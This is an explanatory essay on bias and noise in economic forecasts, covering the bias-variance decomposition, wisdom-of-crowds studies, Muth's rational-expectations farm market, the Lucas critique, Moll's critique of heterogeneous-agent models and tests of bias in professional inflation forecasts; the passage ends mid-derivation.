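# Bias and Noise in Expectations: Why Economic Models Need the Average Guess to Be Unbiased

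## Bias, noise and what averaging removes

In economics, an expectation is a person's forecast of a future quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, the price of wheat at harvest or a company's profit. Farmers plant, workers bargain over pay and investors buy shares before they learn whether their forecasts were right, so today's prices and output depend partly on guesses about tomorrow's. Most forecasts turn out wrong. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so someone who expected 5% inflation and got 3% has an error of −2 percentage points.

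Most economic models depend on the average guess rather than any one person's, because a market price reflects many people's decisions. Noise is the part of an error that is particular to one person, averages zero and is unrelated to other people's errors, so it cancels out across many forecasts. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and averaging does not remove it. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, illustrate the difference with two invented forecasters. Alice always expects to win the lottery and never does. Bob's view of the economy depends on whether his football team won yesterday. Bob's neighbours support other teams, so across enough of them the effects of wins and losses balance. If everyone shared Alice's optimism, the average expectation would still be too high, and people would buy too many lottery tickets.

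Standard models assume rational expectations, meaning that people's expectations match the model's own predictions, so nothing known at the time could have predicted their errors. Thomas Sargent, a pioneer of the theory, explains in an article for the online economics library Econlib that people with rational expectations often make mistakes but do not persistently err in the same direction.

### Splitting the error in two

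Suppose an emperor is 200 cm tall. His subjects have never seen him, and their guesses average 180 cm with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 cm. Two of them guess 190 and 170 cm. Their errors are 10 and 30 cm, the squared errors are 100 and 900, and the mean squared error is 500. If both had guessed 180 cm, it would have been 400. The scatter added 100, which is the square of the standard deviation, and scatter around the average guess always adds this amount.

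Let x be the true height, F the guess of a subject picked at random, and m the mean of all the guesses. The error splits into two pieces, x − F = (x − m) + (m − F), and squaring gives

(x − F)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − F) + (m − F)².

Now average over all the subjects. The middle term drops out, because guesses above m and guesses below it balance by the definition of a mean. What remains is the bias-variance decomposition:

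mean squared error = (x − m)² + average of (m − F)² = bias² + variance.

For the emperor, 500 = 20² + 10².

Polling more subjects and averaging their answers doesn't reduce the bias, because the mean of many guesses still centres on 180 cm. But the variance of the mean of n independent guesses is only 1/n of the variance of a single guess. The expected squared error is therefore 400 + 100/n, which is 500 for one subject, 410 for ten and 401 for a hundred. Most of the reduction comes from the first few subjects. Polling the whole empire would give a mean very close to 180 cm, with an expected squared error still about 400.

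### Guesses that resemble one another

The term 100/n assumes that the subjects err independently. Suppose instead that a rumour about the emperor's height is going round, and that it nudges everybody's guess up or down together. Write r for the correlation between any two people's deviations from 180, and s² for the variance of a single guess. The sum of n guesses contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives

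variance of the mean = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

As n grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. With r = 0.3, the expected squared error is 430 + 70/n, which is 437 with ten subjects and never falls below 430. Only 70 of the original variance of 100 was noise, and the other 30 came from the rumour.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same formula to hiring panels and review committees, restating it to show that n correlated judges are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. At r = 0.3, that number never exceeds three and a third. In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators whose similar training makes their biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their occasional slips still average out, so the panel grows more confident while staying almost as biased as a single member.

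Two guesses from the same person are more highly correlated than guesses from different people, so averaging them removes less error. The blog post *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes a survey in which nearly 7,000 readers estimated a distance to Moscow twice. The correct answer was 2,486 km, and a single guess was off by 918 km on average. Averaging the guesses of two random people reduced the error to 714 km, but averaging one person's two guesses reduced it only to 916 km. The post also describes a much larger study of a Dutch casino's contest to guess the number of objects in a container. In that study, averaging infinitely many guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging one guess each from two people, which is the limit the head-count formula gives for r = 0.5.

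Conversation can bias guesses as well as correlate them. The statistician Ed George, answering viewers' questions for PBS's *Wisdom of the Crowds* (2008), imagined a farmer at a cattle fair who advises everyone to guess low. The guesses would then be closer together, but their mean would be further from the truth.

### Averaging over people and averaging over time

In a single poll, a rumour that moves everyone's guess at once looks the same as a bias, because averaging removes neither. Arbuzov notes that noise shared by all the judges at one sitting would act exactly like a shared bias. Separating the two requires another poll later, when the old rumour has died out and a new one may move guesses the other way.

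The same is true of economic forecasts, as the example of Bob's football team shows. If everyone in the country supports the same team, its defeat on Saturday lowers every forecast on Sunday. Juodis and Kučinskas call this a sentiment shock, a shared mood with no basis in economic news, and distinguish it from noise. Real events can also push all forecasts off in the same direction. An unforeseeable oil embargo makes every inflation forecast from the month before too low, including the best possible one, and averaging cannot remove that error however large the survey is.

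A fourth kind of error, conditional bias, can be missed when errors are averaged over time. Suppose forecasters always overreact to news, expecting too much after good news and too little after bad. Over many years the two mistakes can balance, making the average error zero, but anyone who knows the latest news can still predict the direction of the next error.

| Kind of error | Averaged over many people at one date | Averaged over many dates |
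|---|---|---|
| Noise | Disappears | Disappears |
| Passing shared mood | Stays | Disappears |
| Unforeseeable event | Stays | Disappears |
| Shared conditional bias | Stays | Can disappear, though the errors remain predictable |
| Shared lasting bias | Stays | Stays |

Averaging over time is less effective in practice than averaging over people, because there are fewer years of data than people to survey. Suppose unforeseeable events move annual inflation with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each year's surprise is independent of the last. Over sixteen years, even the best possible forecasts would have an average error with a standard deviation of 2/√16, or half a point, so a real bias of half a point would be hard to detect. *Consumer Sentiment*, an analysis of the University of Michigan's household survey, faced this problem when it found that people's errors did not average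 out over almost twenty years, partly because households underestimated how far inflation would fall in the early 1980s. The paper calls the expectations biased "at least ex post", a qualification that matters because a large, one-time fall in inflation may have surprised reasonable people too.

### Biased people with an unbiased average

"Bias" can also mean cognitive bias, which is easy to confuse with statistical bias. A cognitive bias is a habit of thought that systematically leads a person away from sound reasoning, such as giving too much weight to one's own experience. Statistical bias is a tendency for errors to fall in one direction, whatever the cause. A crowd can be statistically biased even when everyone reasons well. For example, people who carefully measure the distance to Moscow on the same distorted map will all err in the same direction. Statisticians sometimes deliberately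 choose a slightly biased estimate because it is much less erratic than an unbiased one.

People who all have the same cognitive bias can still produce a good average. In *You know what's on our shopping list*, on the research blog Data Colada, Nelson (2014) reports asking 397 people whether they had bought each of 18 common items on a supermarket trip, and what percentage of the other respondents had. For laundry detergent, the right answer was 42%. Buyers put the figure at 69%, and non-buyers put it at 29%. Buyers gave the higher estimate for all 18 items. Psychologists call this tendency to assume that other people are like oneself the false consensus effect.

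The same habit makes buyers guess too high and non-buyers guess too low. For the detergent, the typical buyer was off by 27 points and the typical non-buyer by 13. But weighting their two estimates by the 42% who bought and the 58% who did not gives an average of about 46%, four points above the truth. Across the items, the average estimate and the true percentage correlated at 0.95.

That correlation is slightly less impressive than it looks, because it measures whether the crowd ranks and spaces the items properly and would be just as high if every average were ten points too large. The detergent figures are better evidence that the errors cancelled. They cancelled because the sample held buyers and non-buyers in their true proportions, and a survey of buyers alone would have kept the whole 27 points. So a catalogue of cognitive biases, however well documented, does not show whether an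 average expectation is biased, because that depends on the direction of each person's bias and how many people lean each way.

### Crowds that guessed well, and others

Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 guesses of an ox's dressed weight from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. He found that the median guess was 1,207 lb and the actual weight was 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and corrected these figures to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb. Averaging was nearly as accurate in the 1980s, when, according to Mind Matters (2020), the finance professor Jack Treynor showed 56 students a jar of 850 jelly beans. Their average guess was 871, and only one student came closer.

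The bias in these stories is surprisingly small. Hardly any student could judge the jar accurately, yet their overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, which needs an explanation. The stories are usually told to show that a crowd's average guess is more accurate than its members' guesses, but any average of scattered guesses is more accurate than many of the individual ones.

The average guess is often biased. In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) showed 812 people one of five jars each, holding between 54 and 27,852 objects, and offered a prize for the closest guess. The median guess was too low for four of the five jars, and the mean was too high for four of the five. Most people underestimate a large number of objects, while a few guess wildly high and raise the mean. For the jar of 659 objects,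 the curves the team fitted to all the guesses imply a median of about 560 and a mean of about 735. With more people, the median and mean would settle closer to those values rather than to 659.

Measuring the bias and correcting for it helped. In these data, the logarithm of the median guess was about 0.87 times the logarithm of the true number, plus 0.68. Solving that equation for the true number turns a median guess of 560 into an estimate of about 660. Kao and colleagues built three corrected averages this way, and in simulations each came closer to the truth than the usual averages in 58 to 78% of trials. The advantage was somewhat smaller when they drew samples from the real guesses. The method also requires jars with known contents for calibration.

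To test the effect of other people's opinions, the team also showed the 602 people who had guessed the number of objects in the 659-object jar an invented "average" of earlier guesses and let them revise their own. Of these, 371 did, and averages above a person's own guess had more influence than averages below it. Sharing opinions can therefore shift the mean as well as make the guesses less independent.

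Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, suspect that people mostly retell the successes of crowds. They cite a crowd that missed the number of candies in a jar by 16.5% and the number of pages in a book by 28.4%. To avoid selecting favourable cases, they used 15,455 sets of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. The mean forecast beat most of the participants in only 67% of the sets, and its typical error was 20%, against about 22% for a forecaster picked at random. For comparison, Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, had simulated crowds of unbiased, independent forecasters, and those crowds beat most of their members practically every time.

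Real forecasters clearly share much of their error, but that doesn't establish that they share a bias, because a recession that nobody predicted also produces shared error. When the outcome falls far outside the range of forecasts, every forecast on the outcome's side of the mean is more accurate than the mean, and that is about half of them. The two papers also treat lopsided guesses as a sign of bias, which seems hasty, since the guesses Galton collected were lopsided and their mean was exactly right.

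### Does the advantage depend on squaring?

All the scores so far use squared error, and a standard objection is that the advantage of averaging comes from that choice. Consider the two subjects who guessed 190 and 170 cm for the emperor's height of 200 cm. Under squared error, a guess picked at random has an average penalty of 500 and the mean guess has a penalty of 400, so averaging does better. If the penalty is the distance from the true height, both figures are 20. If it is the square root of that distance, each extra centimetre of error adds less than the one before. The average penalty for a random guess is then about 4.3 and the penalty for the mean guess is about 4.5, so picking one at random does better than averaging.

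Jensen's inequality implies that the mean guess does at least as well, on average, as a guess picked at random from the group when the penalty for error is convex, meaning that each further centimetre of error adds at least as much penalty as the one before. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), a mathematical study of biased and correlated judges, uses squared error and acknowledges that another measure of accuracy could change its conclusions.

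The objection is correct, though limited, and it weakens one popular argument. For any set of guesses, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their guesses. This identity, which some writers call the diversity prediction theorem, is a rearrangement of the bias-variance decomposition. It holds for any set of numbers, even ones unrelated to the quantity being guessed, so it doesn't prove that varied groups are wise, though those writers read it that way. Nor does it imply that the mean beats most individuals. Reia and Fontanari found a forecast in which about 85% of the participants did better than the mean.

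But the square-root example works only if everyone is wrong on the same side. If the guesses are 190 and 210, their mean, 200, is exactly right under any penalty. Plain distance, probably the most natural penalty, is convex, so averaging either helps or makes no difference. And a person who faced a square-root penalty would have no reason to report the mean guess. They would do better to pool people's beliefs about the probability of each height and then choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty.

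The objection matters even less for economic models, because the averaging happens whether or not anyone calculates an average. The wheat that reaches a market is the sum of what all the farmers grew. If each farmer plants in proportion to the price he expects, one farmer's excess offsets another's shortfall, and only the error they share changes the total.

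## Muth's farm market: what the models ask of the average guess

A farmer has to decide in spring how much to plant, months before he learns what the crop will sell for. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, modelled a market of such farmers and worked out which average forecast would be unbiased. The current meaning of "rational expectations" comes from his paper, and in the 1970s economists began building models of whole economies on the same assumption.

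### A price that depends on its own forecast

The crop takes one season to grow, and nobody can store it. Muth measures prices and quantities from equilibrium, their level in a normal year, so a price of 5 is 5 above normal and a price of 0 is normal. Consumers buy less when the price p is high, and their demand is −bp. Farmers grow more when they expect a high price. Their output is ge + u, where e is the average expected price and u is a supply shock, such as unusual weather, that averages zero. The slopes b and g measure how strongly consumers and farmers respond to price. The price settles where consumers buy the whole crop, so −bp = ge + u, which gives

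p = −(g/b)e − u/b.

When farmers expect a higher price, they plant more, which lowers the price they get. Their guess changes the outcome, whereas Galton's ox weighed the same whatever the crowd guessed. Only one average guess is unbiased here. Because u averages zero, a forecast e leads to an average price of −(g/b)e. An unbiased forecast must equal that price, so e = −(g/b)e, or (1 + g/b)e = 0. Both slopes are positive, so the bracket is larger than 1 and e must be 0.

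Suppose b = 2g and the weather is normal, so p = −e/2. If half the farmers expect a price of 20 and half expect −20, half plant too much and half too little, so the total crop and the price are normal. Every farmer is off by 20, yet the price is the same as if they had all been right. If they all expect 10, their extra planting lowers the price to −5, and the forecast error is −15. A forecaster who predicted this could announce a price of −5, but if every farmer believed him, they would plant less and the price would be 2.5. Only a forecast of 0 remains correct when every farmer acts on it.

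Muth assumed straight-line supply and demand, normally distributed shocks, and certainty equivalence, which lets a decision-maker plan for the mean price and ignore the rest of the distribution. If supply or demand isn't a straight line, the errors in scattered guesses may not cancel. Suppose a normal crop is 10 tonnes per farm, each unit of expected price adds a tonne, and each unit of actual price cuts demand by two tonnes per farm. Half the farmers expect a price 20 above normal and plant enough for 30 tonnes each. The other half expect a price 20 below normal, which would imply a crop of −10 tonnes, so they plant nothing. Farms then grow 15 tonnes on average instead of 10, and the price falls to 2.5 below normal, although the average guess was the normal price.

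### Farmers who expect last year's price

The older account of such markets is the cobweb model, named for the zigzag that prices and quantities trace on a graph. It assumes that farmers expect last season's price to persist. With b = 2g and normal weather, the price goes from 8 to −4, then 2, then −1. If farmers respond more strongly than consumers do, say with g = 1.5b, the price goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27, and the swings keep growing.

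The cobweb farmers' bias is conditional. Their overestimates and underestimates alternate, but with b = 2g the next error averages −1.5 times last season's price, so anyone who remembers that price can predict whether the farmers will guess too high or too low. The economist Henry Schultz had noticed that such farmers never learn from experience, but he did not dismiss this as extremely improbable.

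Muth thought the evidence was against it. Heady and Kaldor had found in 1954 that average expectations of farm prices were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, though individuals disagreed widely. Other studies found that expected and actual changes tended to go in the same direction, whereas the cobweb model ordinarily implies opposite directions. (People also understated the changes, which Muth put down to a statistical regression effect.)

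The main evidence for the cobweb model was that the prices of hogs, cattle and potatoes rise and fall in fairly regular cycles. But random shocks can produce such cycles even if nobody makes a systematic mistake. The observed cycles were also too long for the cobweb model, which, with random shocks, predicts price peaks less than three production periods apart on average. Coase and Fowler pointed out in 1935 that the hog cycle was too long for the theory, and a chart of cattle prices that supporters cited would fit only if cattle took five to seven years to produce. Muth warned that shocks lasting several seasons would also lengthen the cycles, so the cycle lengths are evidence against the cobweb model but don't prove his own.

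The cobweb rule was also easy to improve on. At a panel held for the fiftieth anniversary of Muth's paper, Robert Lucas, who did much to bring rational expectations into macroeconomics, said that Muth had been beating a dead horse (transcript in Hoover and Young 2013, *Rational Expectations*). Farmers can easily forecast better than the cobweb rule and still be biased.

### When individual errors stop cancelling

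Muth's model allows farmers to disagree and some of them to forecast badly. He argues that individual deviations from the rational forecast have a negligible effect on the market as long as one farmer's deviation is not strongly correlated with those of the others. The model needs modifying only if the correlation is large and depends systematically on other explanatory variables.

In a large market, farmers' errors can affect the price even if they are not "strongly" correlated. Suppose there are 10,000 farmers whose guesses have a standard deviation of 10. If their errors are independent, the average guess has a standard deviation of 0.1, and with b = 2g this moves the price by only about 0.05. A correlation of 0.05 between any two farmers' errors, which would be hard to notice, raises the standard deviation of the average guess to about 2.2 and the price effect to about 1.1, more than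 twenty times its size under independence.

The rest of Muth's condition explains why a shared error need not ruin the model. A passing mood unrelated to anything else in the market affects the price exactly as the weather does. Prices vary more, but an economist can count the mood as part of u and leave the equations unchanged. This no longer works if the shared error depends on last year's price or harvest, because the error then changes how each year's price is related to the past.

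Muth worked through one error of this sort. In his example, farmers multiply the effect of the latest shock by some factor, which is above 1 if they overreact to the news and below 1 if they underreact. When shocks are independent from year to year, this year's drought carries no information about next year's price. The factor then makes no difference, because the correct weight on the drought is zero and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

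When shocks are permanent, the factor matters. Take g = 1 and b = 2, and suppose that a new seed raises output by 6 for good. The first large crop surprises everyone and the price drops to −3. In later seasons, farmers who understand the change plant somewhat less, expect a price of −2 and get it. The second season turns out differently for farmers who misjudge the news:

| Farmers' weight on the new seed | Expected price | Actual price | Forecast error |
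|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct weight | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Correct weight | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Twice the correct weight | −3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

In Muth's example, the farmers misjudge only the newest shock, so by the third season the price is −2 in every case. The price is wrong for one season after every lasting change.

The same equations describe a market in which everyone forecasts sensibly but only half the farmers have heard about the seed. The average forecast then underreacts to the news, even though no farmer underreacts to what he knows. A conditional bias in the average forecast is therefore weak evidence of faulty reasoning.

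The harmless case is also limited to people who exaggerate or discount a real signal. Cobweb farmers respond to last year's price even when shocks are independent and that price has no bearing on the next one, so their mistake disturbs the market every season.

### Why should the average be right?

Muth's most important reason is that if the economist's model predicted prices much better than the farmers did, someone who knew the model could profit by storing the crop (if it keeps), running a farm or selling forecasts. Those opportunities disappear once the farmers' average expectation matches the model's prediction.

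This argument rightly concerns shared errors, since scattered errors leave the price where it should be and give a speculator nothing to bet on. How much of a shared error would disappear is less clear. Suppose again that b = 2g and that farmers expect 10, except that half of them now learn the model and allow for the others' mistake. The informed half expect −2, so the average expectation is 4 and the price is −2, as they expected. Without any informed farmers, it would have been −5. The informed farmers reduce the mispricing by more than half, but they can't remove it unless they expand their farms or teach their neighbours.

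The incentive to learn also fades quickly as the bias shrinks. When supply and demand are linear, a farmer's loss from planting the wrong amount grows with the square of his error. If the common bias were 1 instead of 10, each farmer would lose a hundredth as much, but the price would still move a tenth as far. Where the crop can be stored, Muth showed that reasonably well-informed speculators make prices steadier by spreading each shock over several seasons. But in his formula they hold smaller stocks when the price is harder to predict, because they dislike risk. Evidence from share markets on whether traders remove mispricing in practice is mixed.

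Muth also valued having one principle for every market instead of a separate forecasting rule for each. He added "if true", and there are reasons to doubt that it is equally true everywhere. At the anniversary panel that Hoover and Young moderated, the economist Robert Shiller recalled that when he wanted to study house prices, he found no trustworthy index of them, so he helped create one. Home buyers could hardly have been making the best statistical forecast from data that nobody had collected. *Hayek, Radner and Rational-Expectations Equilibrium*, a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, argues that although people may well have expert knowledge of the one market they trade in, forecasting all prices at once, including their effects on one another, would take something close to omniscience.

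His remaining reason was that the assumption is easy to modify. An economist can start from the rational forecast and add poor memory, missing information or a systematic bias. The example of the new seed supports him, at least for a market with a single price.

None of these reasons is evidence that people's average forecasts are unbiased, and Muth wrote that the only real test was whether theories with rational expectations explained the facts better than their rivals. He later tried this test himself. Michael Lovell, a former colleague, told Hoover and Young's panel that Muth had analysed the forecasts of five firms and published the results in 1985. They did not support the rational, naive or extrapolative models. They consistently supported only a model of how people revise their expectations, and Muth called the findings tentative because he had so few firms. In a 1984 letter to Lovell,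 Muth wrote that he was surprised nobody had proposed serious alternatives, and he suggested including the cognitive biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had documented. Lucas told the panel that he didn't see how this affected the value of Muth's contribution.

### Fooling people and beating the market

Lucas and Thomas Sargent extended the idea from farm markets to inflation. Economists had long observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve, and many explained it by forecast errors. In his Econlib article *Rational Expectations*, Sargent quotes Robert Hall's description of the thinking in 1973, when economists thought the benefits of inflation came from a policy that tricked people into working and producing more.

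Suppose output rises 1% above normal for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds the average expectation. If people always expect last year's inflation, a central bank can keep output 1% above normal by letting inflation rise one point every year, because people's guesses will always be one point too low. If expectations are rational, people see the pattern and expect the extra point, so output returns to normal while inflation keeps rising. Only unpredictable policy still affects output, lowering it as often as raising it. Sargent calls this the policy ineffectiveness proposition.

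The proposition rules out a conditional bias, in which expectations lag behind the bank's own actions. The bank needs this kind of bias to exploit people's errors. If people instead always expected one point more inflation than the bank's policy would produce, output would stay 1% below normal whichever policy the bank chose, so it couldn't raise output by choosing higher inflation. Sargent also notes that the result covers only policies that work by misleading people. A change in tax rates can affect people however well they forecast, because it alters what they gain from working or saving.

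Lucas also objected that the older models treated people's forecasting rule as fixed. In Muth's market with permanent shocks, the best forecast is a weighted average of past prices. The weight on the latest price is b/(b + g), or two thirds when b = 2g, and the weights on earlier prices shrink steadily. Suppose the government starts buying crops whenever the price falls, which makes demand more responsive and raises b to 4g. The best weight on the latest price is then four fifths. An economist who had estimated two thirds from old data would misjudge the scheme's effect, because the scheme gives farmers a reason to forecast differently. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

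These results changed the field even though the first models built on them did not last. In Hoover and Young, Lucas said that Sargent and Neil Wallace caused a shock by changing only the expectations in a standard Keynesian model. He thought neither of them would have defended that model as the right account of the American economy. Lucas's own model was meant to explain the Phillips curve, and he told the panel that it basically didn't work.

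For share prices, the same assumption implies that nobody can predict returns beyond a fair reward for waiting and for risk. Sargent explains that investors buy the shares they expect to do unusually well and sell the others, which moves prices until every share offers the same expected return after allowing for risk. Prices then already reflect everything investors can foresee, so only news can change them. Because news is by definition unpredictable, share prices follow a random walk when adjusted for dividends and interest. Sargent considers the theory a very good first approximation.

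An unbiased average guess is not always enough for that result. In *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability*, Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2016) model traders who each overrate the accuracy of their own information relative to everyone else's. Their beliefs about accuracy can be correct on average, but the market price depends on the square roots of those beliefs. If one trader rates a signal's accuracy at 9 and another rates it at 1, the average is 5, whose square root is about 2.24, but the average of the two square roots is 2. The price then moves too little when information arrives, and returns become predictable even though the average belief is unbiased. The errors don't cancel because the relationship is curved, as with the farmer who couldn't plant less than nothing.

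### From the right mean to the right distribution

Muth stated his hypothesis in terms of whole probability distributions, but he applied it only to linear models, where nothing but the mean matters. His farmers therefore needed only the correct mean. In a 1971 paper on firms that invest without knowing future demand, Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott made the stronger assumption that the prices firms anticipate have the same probability distribution as the prices that occur. Moll (2025), in *The trouble with rational expectations in heterogeneous agent models*, traces today's assumption to that paper.

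The difference matters to anyone who faces risk. Consider a household that is certain its mortgage rate will be 4% next year, when the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. Its forecast is unbiased, but it may borrow too much because it sees no danger of a 6% rate. A thousand such households would all make this mistake, and their average forecast would still be unbiased.

Strictly speaking, models of this type leave no room for noise in expectations either, since people with the same information must hold the same beliefs. Sargent calls this a "communism of models" in *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2005), because the people in the model, the economist studying them and God all share one view of how the economy works. Economists who use such models may still hope that scattered errors cancel, but they can't assume this when households' decisions don't respond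 linearly to their expectations.

### Forecasting everyone else's wealth

Moll's own complaint is about the models economists now use to study inequality and its effect on the wider economy. Households in these models differ in income and wealth, and they want to forecast wages and interest rates, which depend on how wealth is distributed. If wealth shifts from households that save a lot to households that spend most of what they get, total saving falls, and next year's interest rate changes even though total wealth is the same today. Someone with rational expectations who is considering a mortgage would therefore have to forecast the distribution of wealth across the whole economy, which would require knowing everyone else's saving plans.

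Under rational expectations, households can't forecast interest rates from today's rate alone, because two economies with the same rate today but different distributions of wealth will tend to have different rates tomorrow. Households therefore have to track the distribution, though they care about it only because it helps them forecast prices. A computer might approximate it with 100,000 numbers, all of which enter each household's decision problem. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the Master equation, or sometimes the "Monster equation". Moll argues that if the best available methods struggle to solve it, economists can't plausibly assume that households can solve it. The difficulty also keeps economists from using these models to study financial crises, in which large shocks and sudden changes in behaviour matter most.

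This argument is strong against the full assumption but weaker against Muth's. Muth said that businesspeople's calculations need not resemble the economist's equations. A household might learn from experience to forecast interest rates without bias, just as people catch a ball without solving equations of motion. But it can't easily learn from experience the probability of events it has hardly ever seen, such as a banking collapse, and those are the events Moll wants the models to explain.

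Farmers in Muth's market can learn the unbiased forecast from experience. Suppose g = 1.5b, the case in which cobweb prices swing ever more widely, and the farmers start by expecting 10. This time, they then expect the average of all the prices they have seen. The first price is −15, so they next expect −15, and the price jumps to 22.5. Their next three expectations are 3.75, 0.63 and 0.23, approaching the unbiased forecast of 0. Economists call this method least-squares learning. In Evans and Honkapohja's interview, Sargent says that he took up such models to answer critics who thought rational expectations credited people with too much knowledge. He and others found that learning often does lead to rational expectations if people start with the right variables and the right type of equation. Moll cautions that learning may be slow, and that in a changing economy it may never lead to rational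 expectations.

Moll considers several replacements for rational expectations, including learning, simple rules of thumb, and models that take expectations straight from surveys. In all of them, people forecast prices directly rather than who will own what. He wants a replacement to make the models easier to solve, to agree with the evidence on what people expect, and to let beliefs change when policy does. He excludes the usual versions of several popular theories of bias because they require calculating the rational forecast first and then distorting it. Diagnostic expectations, for instance, exaggerate the probability of whatever recent news has made more likely. Such theories follow Muth's advice to start from rationality and modify it, but they don't make a model easier to solve when nobody can calculate the rational forecast.

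Work on the alternatives has moved quickly. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, show that a model with adaptive learning can avoid the Master equation and use much simpler equations instead. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) adapts reinforcement learning, an artificial intelligence method in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The households in its model know their own finances but learn about prices from simulated histories of the economy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the method solves a standard model with unequal households in about 55 seconds, with results that match a rational-expectations solution.

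That match weakens Moll's objection for this model, because households that look only at prices end up behaving much as if they had solved the Monster equation. But no real household can replay the economy many times before taking out a mortgage, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that its algorithm is not an empirically realistic theory of expectations.

The main defence of rational expectations is more that it limits what economists can assume than that it is realistic. Moll quotes Sargent's remark that there are infinitely many ways to be wrong and only one way to be correct. An economist who may choose people's beliefs freely can explain any boom or slump by assuming enough optimism or pessimism. Under rational expectations, beliefs follow from the rest of the model, so the economist can't adjust them separately. Lucas recalled at Hoover and Young's panel that before rational expectations,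 economists could write down almost any model and claim that it fitted the data, but afterwards the data rejected nearly every model they wrote.

Economists did not always accept those rejections. Sargent told Evans and Honkapohja that after about five years of such tests, Lucas and Prescott both complained to him that too many good models were failing. Many researchers turned to calibration. In one common form, they take a model's numbers from earlier studies and check only whether it matches selected features of the data. The assumption therefore disciplined models less in practice than in principle. That discipline is a reason for economists to prefer the assumption, but it does not show whether people's forecasts are biased.

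Surveys can also limit an economist's freedom to invent beliefs, because they record what people say they expect. They can't by themselves show what people would expect under a policy that no government has tried. Researchers have begun to ask people for forecasts under hypothetical policies, but as Moll points out, every new policy would then need a new survey.

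## Professional inflation forecasts: measuring bias and noise

Professional economists have answered the Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter since 1968. About 40 take part in each round, anonymously but under fixed identification numbers, so researchers can follow each one for years. Their errors tend to be similar, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports significant correlation between these errors in forecasts of inflation, output and unemployment. Unforeseeable events can cause this correlation even when forecasts are unbiased, so to detect bias, economists check whether the errors follow a pattern over time.

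### The average error

The simplest test for bias averages the forecast errors, x − F, where x is the outcome and F is the forecast, and divides that average by its standard error. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary by chance. A ratio above about 2 or below about −2 is the usual evidence of bias.

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports average errors for the survey's consensus forecasts up to 2016. For inflation over the coming year in the GDP price index, which covers everything the economy produces, the average error was −0.06 percentage points with a standard error of 0.15. That is only 0.4 standard errors from zero, so there is no sign of bias. For consumer prices, the average error was −0.26 points, just under 2 standard errors from zero. The consensus did clearly worse on interest rates, which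 it overestimated by about half a point. Rates fell for most of the period, and forecasters only partly kept up.

The test is weaker than the length of the survey suggests because the forecast errors overlap. Year-ahead forecasts made in two successive quarters cover nine of the same months, so one surprise can cause errors in both. The errors for GDP price inflation had a standard deviation of 1.14. If the errors were independent, about 190 of them would give a standard error of 1.14/√190, or 0.08. The actual standard error is nearly twice that.

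### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Forecast errors can also average zero because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a forecaster predicts 1% inflation in half the years and 5% in the other half, and inflation averages 2% in the first group of years and 4% in the second. The average error is zero, but anyone who knew this record would raise the low forecasts and lower the high ones.

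Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a test in 1969 that detects this. It fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

x = α + βF + error.

If the forecasts need no correction, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. In the example, outcomes rise by 2 points when forecasts rise by 4, so β is 0.5. Since α is 1.5, the corrected value of a 5% forecast is 1.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4%.

Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, applied both tests to a central bank's forecasts. Four quarters ahead, the average error was 0.13 percentage points, well within what chance could produce. But the fitted line had an intercept of 1.56 and a slope of 0.42, and the test firmly rejected an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. On that line, a forecast of 4% corresponded to actual inflation of about 3.2%, and a forecast of 1% to about 2%.

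At shorter horizons, the forecasts passed both tests until Seong and Lee separated periods of below-target inflation from periods of above-target inflation. One and three quarters ahead, the bank forecast too much inflation in the low periods and too little in the high ones, as if it expected inflation to return to target faster than it did. These conditional biases had largely offset each other in the average. The evidence is limited, though, with only 15 low and 10 high observations three quarters ahead.

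Noise also lowers the slope. If a perfectly good forecast has a variance of 1 and a forecaster adds unrelated noise with a variance of 1, the slope falls to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. An unusually high forecast from this person is probably high partly because of the noise, so the outcome tends to be lower than the forecast. Someone with no noise who exaggerates everything could also have a slope of 0.5, and it is hard to tell the two apart from one person's record. Averaging many people's forecasts removes the noise but leaves any exaggeration they share.

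### Why the reverse regression misleads

It seems just as natural to ask what people had forecast in the years when inflation turned out high. But even the best forecasts look biased this way. Suppose inflation is the forecast plus a surprise that nobody could foresee. The forecasts have a variance of 1 and the surprises a variance of 3, so outcomes have a variance of 4. The covariance between forecasts and outcomes is 1, because the surprises are unrelated to the forecasts. Then

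slope of outcomes on forecasts = 1/1 = 1,

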